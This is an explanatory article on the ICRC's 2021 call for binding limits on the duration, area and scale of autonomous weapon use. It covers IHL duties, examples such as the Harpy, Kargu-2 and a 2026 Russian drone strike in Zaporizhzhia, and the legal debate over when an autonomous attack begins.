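# Limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapon use

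## What the Red Cross proposed in 2021, and why

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already have several kinds. Warships and military bases use air-defence systems that fire on incoming missiles without an order for each shot, and some tanks protect themselves with similar systems. Some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that can stay over an area before diving on a target, can select targets without an operator. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and one idea in those talks is to limit how long such a weapon may operate, over how wide an area, and on what scale.

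The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation mandated by states to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict, has pressed for such limits since 2015. For several years it left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules.

### What the user does not know

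An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect a pattern called its target profile, such as a radar signal, a source of heat or the shape of a vehicle. The profile describes a type of object. The person who activates the weapon chooses that type but not the specific object the weapon strikes.

Suppose a commander launches an armed drone that can fly for an hour over ten kilometres of road, with a target profile based on the shape and heat of an armoured personnel carrier. The commander doesn't know which vehicle the drone will strike, where or when it will strike, or whether it will strike at all. With an ordinary guided missile, someone would have picked one vehicle, at one place and time. The drone may also strike a bus. The ICRC gives cars and buses as examples of civilian objects that might trigger a profile meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers.

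The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons by whether a person chooses the specific target, not by whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon can be technically rudimentary, and that a weapon is not autonomous if it merely navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

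International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, does not ban all autonomous weapons, but it imposes duties on those who use them. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one.

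All of these duties fall on people, and most of them depend on circumstances that change. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank almost always meets that test during a war. Lawyers call it a military objective by nature, because it is military in itself, whatever its current use. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective by use, and it meets the test only while they are using it.

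The ICRC treats an attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. In its view, the commander on the road therefore has to make the legal judgments before knowing the facts of each strike. Those judgments have to cover every strike the drone could make, anywhere on the ten kilometres and at any moment of its active period (the time from activation until it can no longer strike).

### The position of 12 May 2021

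The ICRC asked for two prohibitions and, for whatever they left standing, a set of restrictions.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC particularly had in mind weapons whose targeting criteria change during use and weapons that rely on machine learning. Even specialists find it hard to trace how machine-learning software gets from a sensor reading to a strike. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects. The ICRC argues that IHL already outlaws such weapons as indiscriminate by nature, and that a treaty would make clear which weapons those are.

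The other prohibition would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The legal argument is that soldiers surrender, or react to being wounded, in too many ways for any target profile to capture, and that they can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to a process that reduces a human life to sensor data and removes the chance that someone might hold fire out of restraint. It cites the treaty ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

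For the remaining weapons, those that are predictable enough and target objects, the ICRC recommended a combination of four kinds of limit. It matched each limit with a practice that it said armed forces already followed.

| Kind of limit | What the ICRC recommended | Practice in 2021, as the ICRC described it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | For example, only military objectives by nature | Mostly projectiles, aircraft, warships, military radars, tanks and other military vehicles |
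| Duration, area and scale | Limits that allow human judgement and control over a specific attack | Most weapons are in autonomous mode for short periods only, and many are fixed in place |
| Situations of use | For example, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Mostly places without civilians, or places that barriers, warnings or exclusion zones keep clear of them |
| Human supervision | Effective supervision, with time to intervene and deactivate | An operator watches almost every weapon in real time |

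Limits on targets and situations restrict what the weapon can encounter, while limits on duration, area and scale restrict the length of time, the amount of ground and the number of strikes that a human judgement has to cover. The limits on duration, area and scale are also the least specific item in the table. The ICRC stated only their purpose, "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack", whereas for targets and situations it offered a model rule that a lawyer could apply to a particular mission.

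### Three purposes

The background paper that accompanies the position explains the reasons more fully. It starts with the risk that circumstances will change after launch and invalidate what the user determined about the target's status or about proportionality. According to the ICRC, that risk grows when an attack lasts longer, covers a larger area or could involve more strikes, when the environment is more crowded or fast-moving, and when the targets' legal status can change quickly. Limits in space, time and scale are meant to help in three ways.

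One is awareness at launch. The user should know enough about the situation to anticipate the attack's effects and be reasonably certain that it will be lawful. Reconnaissance might account for most of the vehicles and houses that matter along ten kilometres of road, but not along two hundred. The number of strikes also matters, because proportionality requires the commander to weigh expected harm against expected advantage. A commander who launches one drone with a single warhead has to weigh one explosion in an uncertain place, but launching twenty such drones means weighing up to twenty explosions, in combinations that nobody can list in full.

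Limits on duration and area should also make it less likely that circumstances change during an attack. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that enemy forces were using when the weapon was launched but have stopped using by the time it strikes. Civilians may also have approached a target that was standing alone. A shorter active period leaves less time for such changes, and a smaller area contains fewer people and vehicles whose movements could matter. A cap on the number of strikes restricts how many can follow from an outdated judgement, though it does not make the judgement less likely to go out of date.

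The remaining purpose is supervision, since a person can watch a short, local operation more easily than a long and scattered one. The evidence comes mostly from research on how people handle automated machines. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Human attention varies and fades with time. An operator who has only been monitoring may not understand an emergency quickly enough to act. This problem contributed to two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence system hit friendly forces.

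Numbers make supervision harder still. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of humans, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles, N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need twenty-one. Few armies would staff a swarm that way, since one attraction of autonomous weapons, as the ICRC notes, is that they let armies deploy more armed machines with fewer people.

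Limits on duration, area and scale also keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Nobody can then supervise the weapon, so the limits no longer help by making supervision easier, but whatever the user set before launch still applies. The limits therefore matter most in the missions where a commander has the strongest military reason to use an autonomous weapon.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that they will be more precise than weapons under direct control, or will comply with IHL better than people do, in which case tight limits could lead to more deaths. The ICRC replies that people use both sorts of weapon, so the comparison should be between a person striking a target they have chosen and a person activating a weapon against targets they have not chosen, and the second person knows less. This reply is persuasive as long as a person is able to strike a chosen target.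 Where jamming prevents that, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon may be an artillery barrage or no attack, and the ICRC's comparison does not settle which of the three would be worst for civilians.

### Existing practice and missing numbers

Neither the position nor the background paper sets a maximum number of minutes, square kilometres or strikes. The ICRC presents the limits as a description of what careful armed forces already do, for humanitarian, legal, ethical and operational reasons. Three months later, it told the group of governmental experts discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW that its recommendations were "not ready-made treaty text" and left the finer details to states (*Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, 2021). The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, redrafts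 the limits as proposed treaty provisions. These would restrict the location, time and situation in which a weapon operates and the number of engagements it can undertake, but they contain no figures. In August 2026, with the expert group about to hold its final session, the ICRC (2026) was still asking in general terms for limits on geographic scope, duration and scale.

The appeal to existing practice is useful diplomatically, because a government gives up little by agreeing to what its forces already do. It is a weaker guide to where the limits should lie. The practice is largely that of defensive systems on ships or bases that fire at missiles, which remain military targets throughout their flight. It doesn't show how long a drone should be free to search a road for vehicles. The ICRC's own survey of trends points to weapons that are more mobile and cover wider areas for longer, so the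 practice it relies on is moving away from the limits it wants. Mines are an exception to the claim of careful practice, since the ICRC concedes that armed forces used them far less restrictively, with what it calls unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

### The 2020 report behind the position

The absence of figures goes back to a report that the ICRC published with SIPRI in June 2020 and drew on for its position. Boulanin and colleagues based it partly on a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the target profile, the presence of civilians, the sensors, the communication links and the time a weapon could loiter, and asked what controls each case would need. No single combination of controls suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the permissible duration and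 area would depend on a range of factors, including the weapon and its location, and that setting detailed technical criteria for human control might even be counterproductive.

The 2020 text describes three types of control instead of giving figures. Users can control the weapon's parameters, including its target profile and the time and space in which it operates. They can control the environment, for instance by fencing off an area or declaring an exclusion zone. They can also supervise the weapon and step in if needed. The types compensate for one another, so a weapon that operates for a long period needs a narrower target profile, a tighter area and better fail-safe mechanisms. Most of the 2021 position is recognisable in this scheme. Limits on scale are the least developed part. The text covers duration and area at some length, but its main recommendation on numbers is that users know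 the type and number of munitions an attack can deliver.

Experts at the workshop also disagreed about why limits are needed, which affects how long any limit should last. Some held that the difficulties are technical. In their view, if sensors and software improve enough, users will need less control during an attack, and today's limits could later be relaxed. Others held that IHL requires people to make value judgements in context, so limits would still be needed however much the weapons improved. Both groups accepted, as a minimum, control over the parameters, the environment and the interaction between human and machine. A treaty could satisfy both for now, but in twenty years they would interpret a clause on duration very differently.

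### Why a clock can stand in for a judgement

Ideally, a commander would limit the chance of a wrong strike, meaning a strike on a person or object that the user did not intend to attack or may not lawfully attack. Nobody can measure that chance directly during a war, because it depends on details such as whether soldiers are still using a truck, whether a family has returned to a farmhouse, or whether a bus is running late. Boulanin and colleagues break the difficulty down into four properties of the environment: how predictable it is, how well the user can observe it, how far the user can control it, and how much an enemy will interfere. They argue that the less favorable these properties are, the more the user has to rely on restricting the weapon itself and on supervision.

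Elapsed time, position and the number of strikes are much easier to measure. A timer can end the active period. A geofence, a boundary stored in the weapon's software, is meant to keep strikes inside the permitted area, and a counter can stop them at a set number. These devices don't need a radio link, and they don't have to recognise a truck or interpret what its passengers are doing. These limits are crude substitutes for the conditions that matter, and they work to the extent that risk rises with time, area and the number of strikes, as the ICRC says it does.

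Because the substitute tracks the real risk only loosely, the limit needs a margin. A conservative bound is a limit set tighter than the best estimate requires, to allow for what is unknown. In the road example, suppose the villagers have fled, and the commander's staff expect them to stay away for about an hour but admit they could be back in twenty minutes. An active period of twenty minutes, rather than the hour the best estimate would allow, is conservative because it ends by the time the villagers return even if they stay away for only a third as long as expected. The ICRC does not use the term, but it reasons similarly when it calls for strict constraints "in order to limit the number of potential outcomes" that a commander has to assess.

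The margin disadvantages the attacker. If the villagers stay away for the full hour, the drone stops forty minutes earlier than it had to, and an enemy carrier that arrives in that time gets through. A conservative limit accepts many cases of stopping too early in order to avoid a few of stopping too late.

It also depends on a defensible estimate of the worst case. Twenty minutes is a cautious figure for an empty road. In a market town, where the people around a vehicle change constantly, any active period short enough to be cautious may be too short to be useful. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a user cannot foresee the effects of an attack there from planning assumptions alone, and call for real-time supervision as well as limits on time and space. The ICRC's preferred rule would keep autonomous weapons out of such places.

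## Loitering munitions and other weapons that search for a target

A weapon can use its sensors for guidance, which is steering onto an object that a person has picked, or for search, which is looking for an object that nobody has picked yet. Missiles have used guidance for decades. A weapon that searches for a target and also selects it without a person is autonomous by the ICRC's definition.

Limits on duration and area mostly restrict how long and where a weapon can search for targets. A guided missile goes where someone sent it, so a longer flight mainly gives the surroundings of one known object more time to change. When a weapon is searching, a longer flight also brings new objects into its sensor's view. The search window is the part of the active period in which the weapon is looking for a target. In existing weapons, it ranges from a fraction of a second to several hours.

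The same aircraft can often attack either under a person's control or fully autonomously. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells one such drone, the Mini Harpy, which has full autonomy as an option. Someone who sees one in the air, or finds its wreckage, cannot easily tell which setting its owner used.

### Weapons that search for seconds

The American Phalanx is a radar-directed 20 mm gun that defends warships at close range. In automatic mode, its radar scans the air around the ship, and its computer opens fire on objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile. The gun can search for targets in this mode for hours, but its range is only about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in five seconds. The magazine holds enough ammunition for about twenty seconds of firing, and an operator can stop the gun at any time.

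Vehicle defences react faster still. Israel's Trophy system uses radar panels on a tank to detect an approaching rocket and fires a burst of small projectiles to destroy it. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.6 seconds. That is too short for anyone to review a shot, although the ICRC describes both ship and vehicle defences as supervised systems whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. Users supervise a vehicle defence mostly by deciding when to switch it on, for example when no friendly infantry are standing beside the tank.

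Sensor-fuzed shells, unlike those defensive systems, are used to attack. The Swedish-French BONUS is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions above a place where the gunners expect armoured vehicles. Each submunition spins as it falls, sweeping the ground with an infrared sensor and a laser. According to the makers, it can search up to 32,000 square metres, a circle about 200 metres across. If it detects something with the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug downwards. Otherwise, it destroys itself. Nobody can recall the shell after firing, but its design limits duration, area and scale because the submunitions fall for only seconds, search a small circle and can make at most two strikes between them.

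### Drones that lock on in the last stretch

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers by watching the video. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or comes within range of a jammer, so manufacturers have added small computers that take over at that stage. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image until impact. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law advertises a module that does this for the last 500 metres, a distance the drone covers in 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

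These drones are not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense, because a person has chosen the vehicle. They can still hit the wrong vehicle if the software starts tracking another one beside it, and the pilot can't abort once the link has failed. Enabling them to search for targets would take little technical change. They already carry the camera and the computer, so the software only needs a profile to look for.

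### Weapons that search for hours

The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars, is the best-known weapon with a long search window. Its seeker is a radio receiver that homes in on a radar's own signal, and its target profile is a set of radar frequencies. Its manufacturer, IAI, calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), and lists "Fire and Forget" among its features. Bode and Watts, two academics who study how autonomy changes human control, surveyed 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They report that Israel has sold versions of the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and that outsiders cannot verify whether armed forces have used it in its autonomous mode.

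The later Harop has a camera and an infrared sensor. IAI says in *HAROP* (2025) that it can search a designated area for nine hours "without prior intelligence", and lists command posts, supply depots, tanks, air-defence systems and unmanned boats as targets. It would be hard to write target profiles for all of these. A tank has a recognisable shape, but a supply depot may look like any other warehouse, and whether it is a military objective depends on what is inside. IAI relies on a human operator, who supervises the attack and can abort it. Used this way, the Harop is not an autonomous weapon, despite its long search time.

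The Mini Harpy combines both kinds of seeker. Published figures for its endurance vary. Janes, a defence publisher, reported 120 minutes when the drone was launched in 2019. IAI's website now gives at least 80 minutes, and its brochure, *Mini HARPY* (2025), gives one hour. Changes to the weapon's weight or battery may explain the differences. A commander who relied on the drone running out of power to end its search would want a more reliable figure.

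| Weapon | Sensor and target profile | Time and distance | Strikes | Can a person intervene after activation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Radar; speed and course of a missile | Seconds per target; about 1.5 km | Several, until the magazine is empty | Yes |
| Trophy | Radar; a rocket or missile heading for the vehicle | Under a second at short range | Several, until the launchers are empty | Not for a single shot |
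| BONUS | Infrared and laser; heat and shape of an armoured vehicle | Seconds; a circle 200 m across* | Up to 2 per shell | No |
| Drone with lock-on | Camera; no profile, the pilot marks the object | Last 500 m* | 1 | Until the link fails |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile (retired) | Radar; echo of a ship | Half an hour's flight or more; about 450 km | 1 | No |
| Mini Harpy | Camera, infrared and radio receiver; radars and other fixed or moving targets | 60 to 120 minutes*; 100 km* | 1 | Yes, with a person in control |
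| Harpy | Radio receiver; chosen radar frequencies | Up to 9 hours*; 200 km radio range* | 1 | Not needed for a strike; later versions have a data link |
| Harop | Camera and infrared; the operator picks the target | 9 hours* | 1 | Yes |

\* Maker's figure.

A single-use drone can strike only once, so the danger it poses depends on where and when it strikes.

### One mission, from launch to expiry

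Suppose an air force wants to destroy a radar somewhere in a valley 200 kilometres away. Before launching a Harpy from a canister on a truck, someone enters a flight route, an area to circle and the radar frequencies that count as a match. If the Harpy is in autonomous mode, launching it also activates it, because it needs no further human action to strike.

The flight to the valley takes time. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) gives the original Harpy a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour and an endurance of six hours, and a newer version nine hours. At top speed the Harpy covers 200 kilometres in 65 minutes. The time left for searching is the endurance minus the distance divided by the speed:

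t<sub>search</sub> = E − d / v

For the newer version, that comes to 9 hours minus 65 minutes, or almost 8 hours. The real figure would be lower, because drones rarely reach their top speed and maximum endurance on the same flight.

According to Bode and Watts, the Harpy circles an area and checks each radar signal it receives against the frequencies in its memory. When one matches, it homes in on the source and dives, nearly vertically if necessary, without human supervision. If the radar stops transmitting during the approach, the Harpy can break off and resume circling, so a single search can include several approaches before a strike.

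The person who launches a Harpy chooses a type of radar to attack rather than a particular radar. The weapon's seeker adds little to what that person knows, because it detects only radio signals. It can identify the type of radar with some confidence, but it cannot detect whether the radar stands on an empty hillside or beside an apartment building.

If no radar transmits, the Harpy eventually runs out of fuel. Kelsey Atherton notes for Brookings that loitering munitions, unlike mines, are limited by their flight time, although some can land, refuel and take off again. For those, the limit resets with every landing unless the rules limit the number of landings as well as the hours of flight.

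A Harop on the same mission gives its operator more chances to intervene. Bode and Watts identify four. The operator chooses the area where the drone waits, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before approving the attack, and can call the attack off if something changes. The last three depend on a working data link. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite-navigation jamming, which would let it keep track of its position but would not guarantee that the operator could still see and control it.

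### How much ground a search covers

The ground that a moving sensor sweeps is a strip. Its area is the width of the strip, times the speed of the aircraft, times the time spent searching:

A = w × v × t

This example uses a drone that flies at the Harpy's top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, with a sensor assumed to cover a strip two kilometres wide.

- In 10 minutes it searches 2 × 185 × 1/6, or about 62 square kilometres.
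- In 6 hours it searches 2 × 185 × 6, or 2,220 square kilometres.

The longer search covers 36 times as much ground because it lasts 36 times as long. A narrower sensor reduces both areas by the same proportion. With a camera that covers a strip 200 metres wide, the two searches cover about 6 and 222 square kilometres. A strip is only a rough model for a radio receiver such as the Harpy's, because the receiver can detect a powerful radar from far away but cannot detect one that is not transmitting.

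The formula counts ground each time the sensor passes over it. Suppose the drone has to stay within a permitted area of 100 square kilometres. At 370 square kilometres an hour, it can search the whole area about once every 16 minutes, or about 22 times in six hours. The boundary limits where the drone can search, but each pass is another opportunity to find a vehicle that has driven in since the last one.

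In Bode and Watts's catalogue, the loitering munitions made for use against people and armoured vehicles have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres and can fly for between 15 minutes and 6 hours. A munition with a range of 5 kilometres can reach about 79 square kilometres around its launch point, and one with a range of 50 kilometres can reach about 7,850. A single munition with a narrow camera could not search all of the larger area, but it could strike anywhere inside it unless its user had set a tighter boundary.

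### Why armed forces want long searches

The oldest reason for a weapon to loiter is that radars can be switched off. An air-defence crew that knows anti-radar missiles are nearby can transmit for a few seconds, stop and move. A fast missile has to strike during its short flight, whereas a loitering munition can wait for the next transmission. Bode and Watts report that IAI officials presented the Mini Harpy as a weapon against fast-moving targets that "blink" for only a few seconds at a time. Waiting is useful even without a strike, because a crew that keeps its radar off to avoid attack can't use it to guide missiles at passing aircraft. IAI accordingly advertises the Harpy as a way to open a safe corridor through enemy airspace. A ten-minute limit would remove much of this advantage, since a crew that knew of the limit could switch off its radar for ten minutes and then resume.

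Moving targets are another reason. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, an autonomous weapon that entered service in the 1980s, had a range of about 450 kilometres, far beyond the horizon of the ship that launched it. At roughly 880 kilometres an hour, it took half an hour to fly that far, during which a warship doing 30 knots could travel 28 kilometres in any direction. The target could therefore be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres when the missile arrived, so the missile flew a search pattern and used its own radar to look for a ship. In busy waters, a circle of that size also contains merchant vessels, which a simple radar seeker cannot reliably distinguish from warships. The Navy retired the missile in the 1990s. Faster reporting of the target's position would have shrunk the circle, as would a data link to the missile in flight, which many later weapons use.

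Jamming is the reason given most often today. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard explains that a weapon without an operator can in theory work without a constant communication link, so armed forces can use it where the signal fails. He adds that such weapons may make up for shortages of soldiers and that cheap ones are expendable.

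Jamming justifies hours of independent search only when the target is both beyond the reach of a dependable link and in an unknown place. Armed forces do face such cases, especially deep behind enemy lines. Otherwise, jamming explains only why a weapon might have to finish an attack alone, which lock-on drones already do without searching. A state that cites jamming in general to oppose a limit on duration has not shown that both conditions apply.

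### The case that loitering makes force unpredictable

Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions have already reduced the control people have over specific strikes, even where an operator formally approves each one. Like the ICRC, they trace the problem to longer flights over wider areas. They say it gets worse when the task or environment is more complicated, or when more systems work together. Towns are especially hard because sensors detect only part of what is happening and designers cannot test for every situation. Of the 24 munitions in their catalogue, makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas, and 14 have target profiles meant for people.

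They also compare loitering munitions to explosive weapons with wide-area effects, such as inaccurate rockets, because with either, nobody knows at launch exactly where the warhead will explode. The comparison holds for the commander's uncertainty but is less convincing about the harm. An inaccurate rocket can land on anything within its spread, while a loitering munition goes where something has matched its target profile. A good profile keeps most of the area safe, but if the profile doesn't distinguish buses from troop carriers, the munition may be worse than the rocket because it will steer itself to the buses. Bode and Watts acknowledge the argument by defenders of these weapons that time over a target can help an operator tell combatants from civilians before striking. That benefit requires a person to be watching, so it is lost when the weapon selects the target itself.

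Bode and Watts rely mostly on public sources, including sales material, and acknowledge the limits of this evidence. It shows what manufacturers say the weapons can do, but it is much harder to find out how often soldiers use those capabilities. Many of the munitions seem to have what Bode and Watts call a latent capability to find and strike targets alone, which their owners restrain by how they choose to operate them. A change of software or orders could remove that restraint without any visible change to the weapon. Bode and Watts recommend that states control how long and over what area such weapons operate, and preserve direct human assessment of each target.

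### Libya and the Kargu-2

The first widely reported claim of autonomous use comes from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on the country described fighting from a year earlier, when the Tripoli government's forces pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

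The panel's account groups the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted drones and does not specify which weapon struck which convoy, whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or which mode it was in. Newspapers around the world nevertheless reported that a robot had killed people on its own initiative. The panel's sentence about data connections describes how the weapons could operate, and it is compatible with a pilot having chosen every target. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM has a commercial interest in that denial, which is in tension with its promotion of the drone's machine vision and of swarms of up to twenty.

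Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence in the targeting of only two munitions in their catalogue, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3, so the panel's suspicion was plausible. However, wreckage can identify a drone without showing who or what picked its target. Public evidence indicates that a loitering munition with some capacity for independent attack was probably in use in Libya in 2020, but it is unknown whether it ever attacked independently there.

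### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Claims of autonomous operation in Ukraine go back to 2022, when Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian officer, said in an interview that the country was already carrying out fully robotic operations without human intervention. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a captured Russian drone, the V2U, and assessed that its onboard computer could search for and select targets. The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras.

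The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated it with the help of Ukrainian officials and drone experts. According to The Insider's summary of the findings, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software picked the target during the last part of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone did not reach them because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous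 system killed civilians.

The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone, a cheap Molniya, flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. A drone without an antenna could also fly to a fixed point on a map, so this alone does not show that software chose the target. The computer provides better evidence, because Ukrainian experts found unencrypted images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Only one side in the war has examined that code so far. The Times' reporters saw and photographed modules from two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

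The Molniya appears to have been an autonomous weapon with a very small search area and a search window of perhaps a minute or less. From the reported design, its software looks for a type of object near the end of a programmed route, so a gas tanker on the street or a gas tank in the yard next door might have set off the same response. A Russian officer might argue that the drone was not searching, because a person chose the petrol station and the software only chose which part of it to hit, much as some missiles aim for the weakest part of a tank. That argument would work if the software could strike nothing except that station.

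Strict limits on duration and area would have allowed this attack with little change. The drone had one warhead, a short search and a precise destination, but it killed three civilians because its destination was a place where civilians buy fuel and it could not fly around a building. The ICRC's model rule on targets would have ruled out the attack because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military objectives by nature. Its rule against using such weapons where civilians are present would also have ruled it out.

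Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, academics writing in Asia Times, see the strike as a sign that a slide towards full autonomy is well under way. Other reports partly support this view. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukrainian forces are running their own tests in Crimea. But until then, according to Meduza, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

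## Limits on duration: what can change before the strike

The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia searched for perhaps a minute. A Harpy can search for hours, and in autonomous mode the person who launches it judges the situation only once, at activation. That judgement has to stay correct for as long as the weapon could strike, and a limit on duration shortens that time.

In October 2025, in the first edition of its paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, the ICRC gave two reasons for treating an attack as beginning at activation. First, IHL requires people to make the legal assessments, and no person takes part after activation. Second, the CCW's amended protocol on mines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine, before anyone drives over it. The ICRC also counts every selection and strike as a separate attack, so a drone that strikes three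 times in six hours carries out three attacks, all of which began when it was activated.

The user's advance judgement must also allow for all "reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances". The user doesn't have to foresee freak events, but many changes are foreseeable over six hours, such as nightfall, the end of the school day or a change of guard. A longer active period therefore gives the user more to consider.

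### When an attack begins

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of these rules, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't say when one starts. For SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) set out the possible answers. If an attack begins when it directly endangers someone, it could start when the weapon selects a target, when it detects a candidate, or at activation, since from then on everything in the area is a potential target. If an attack begins with the act that initiates it, such as laying a mine, the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably activation. They mention a possible exception for weapons that are activated far away and start searching only when they arrive.

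The effect of a time limit depends heavily on when an attack is considered to begin. The Harpy sent to a valley 200 kilometres away flies for 65 minutes and can then search for almost eight hours. If a treaty limited attacks to 30 minutes and counted from activation, the Harpy could not reach the valley in time. If the attack began with the search, the Harpy could search for half an hour, based on a judgement that was already 65 minutes old. If the attack began when the weapon selected a radar, it would consist of little more than the dive, and the treaty would not restrict the search at all.

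The United States told the CCW expert group in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) that activating a weapon might not in itself be an attack. It gives the example of a commander who lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tanks, if any, will come. The commander still has to judge beforehand whether the risk to civilians is excessive, and should consider precautions such as monitoring and self-deactivation. On this view, a time limit is one of several precautions, to be taken if feasible, whereas the ICRC considers it a condition for making the judgement at all.

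Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, rejects the ICRC's reasoning more directly in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one those findings are about. Knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Nobody can complete the duty when the weapon is activated, because there is no specific object to check yet. Sari concludes that the ICRC must either treat all autonomous weapons as unlawful, which it does not, or accept that machines perform part of the legal assessment.

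Sari describes three ways to comply after activation. The weapon could send what its sensors detect to people who then judge the strike, which slows the strike down. It could judge proportionality itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or its makers could program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would rule out many useful strikes. A Harpy could not use the third option, because its radio receiver cannot detect civilians.

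Time limits still have a purpose, even though Sari is right that a commander cannot verify an object the weapon has yet to find. The weapon can confirm only that an object matches a profile, and a person decided before launch that matching objects would be lawful targets. That decision stays valid for a long time if the profile describes enemy air-defence radars, but it may be out of date before the weapon arrives if the profile describes a type of truck that the enemy has borrowed from civilians. Sari also cites the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who argues that settling proportionality at the planning stage is adequate only for autonomous weapons that cannot loiter.

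Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, looks for a middle position in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024). The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates it with a commander who uses one weapon twice in a day. The weapon fires seven shots at four tanks at noon, and six shots at four tanks at three o'clock. That makes thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method, which groups strikes that are close together in time and space, gives five.

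How attacks are counted determines how often the commander has to verify targets or consider cancelling. Kwik argues that counting every shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while counting each activation as one would permit extensive autonomous activity on a single judgement. Under a middle position, a long enough gap between strikes begins a new attack and requires a new judgement. How long the gap must be depends on the context, so the method sets no fixed number of minutes.

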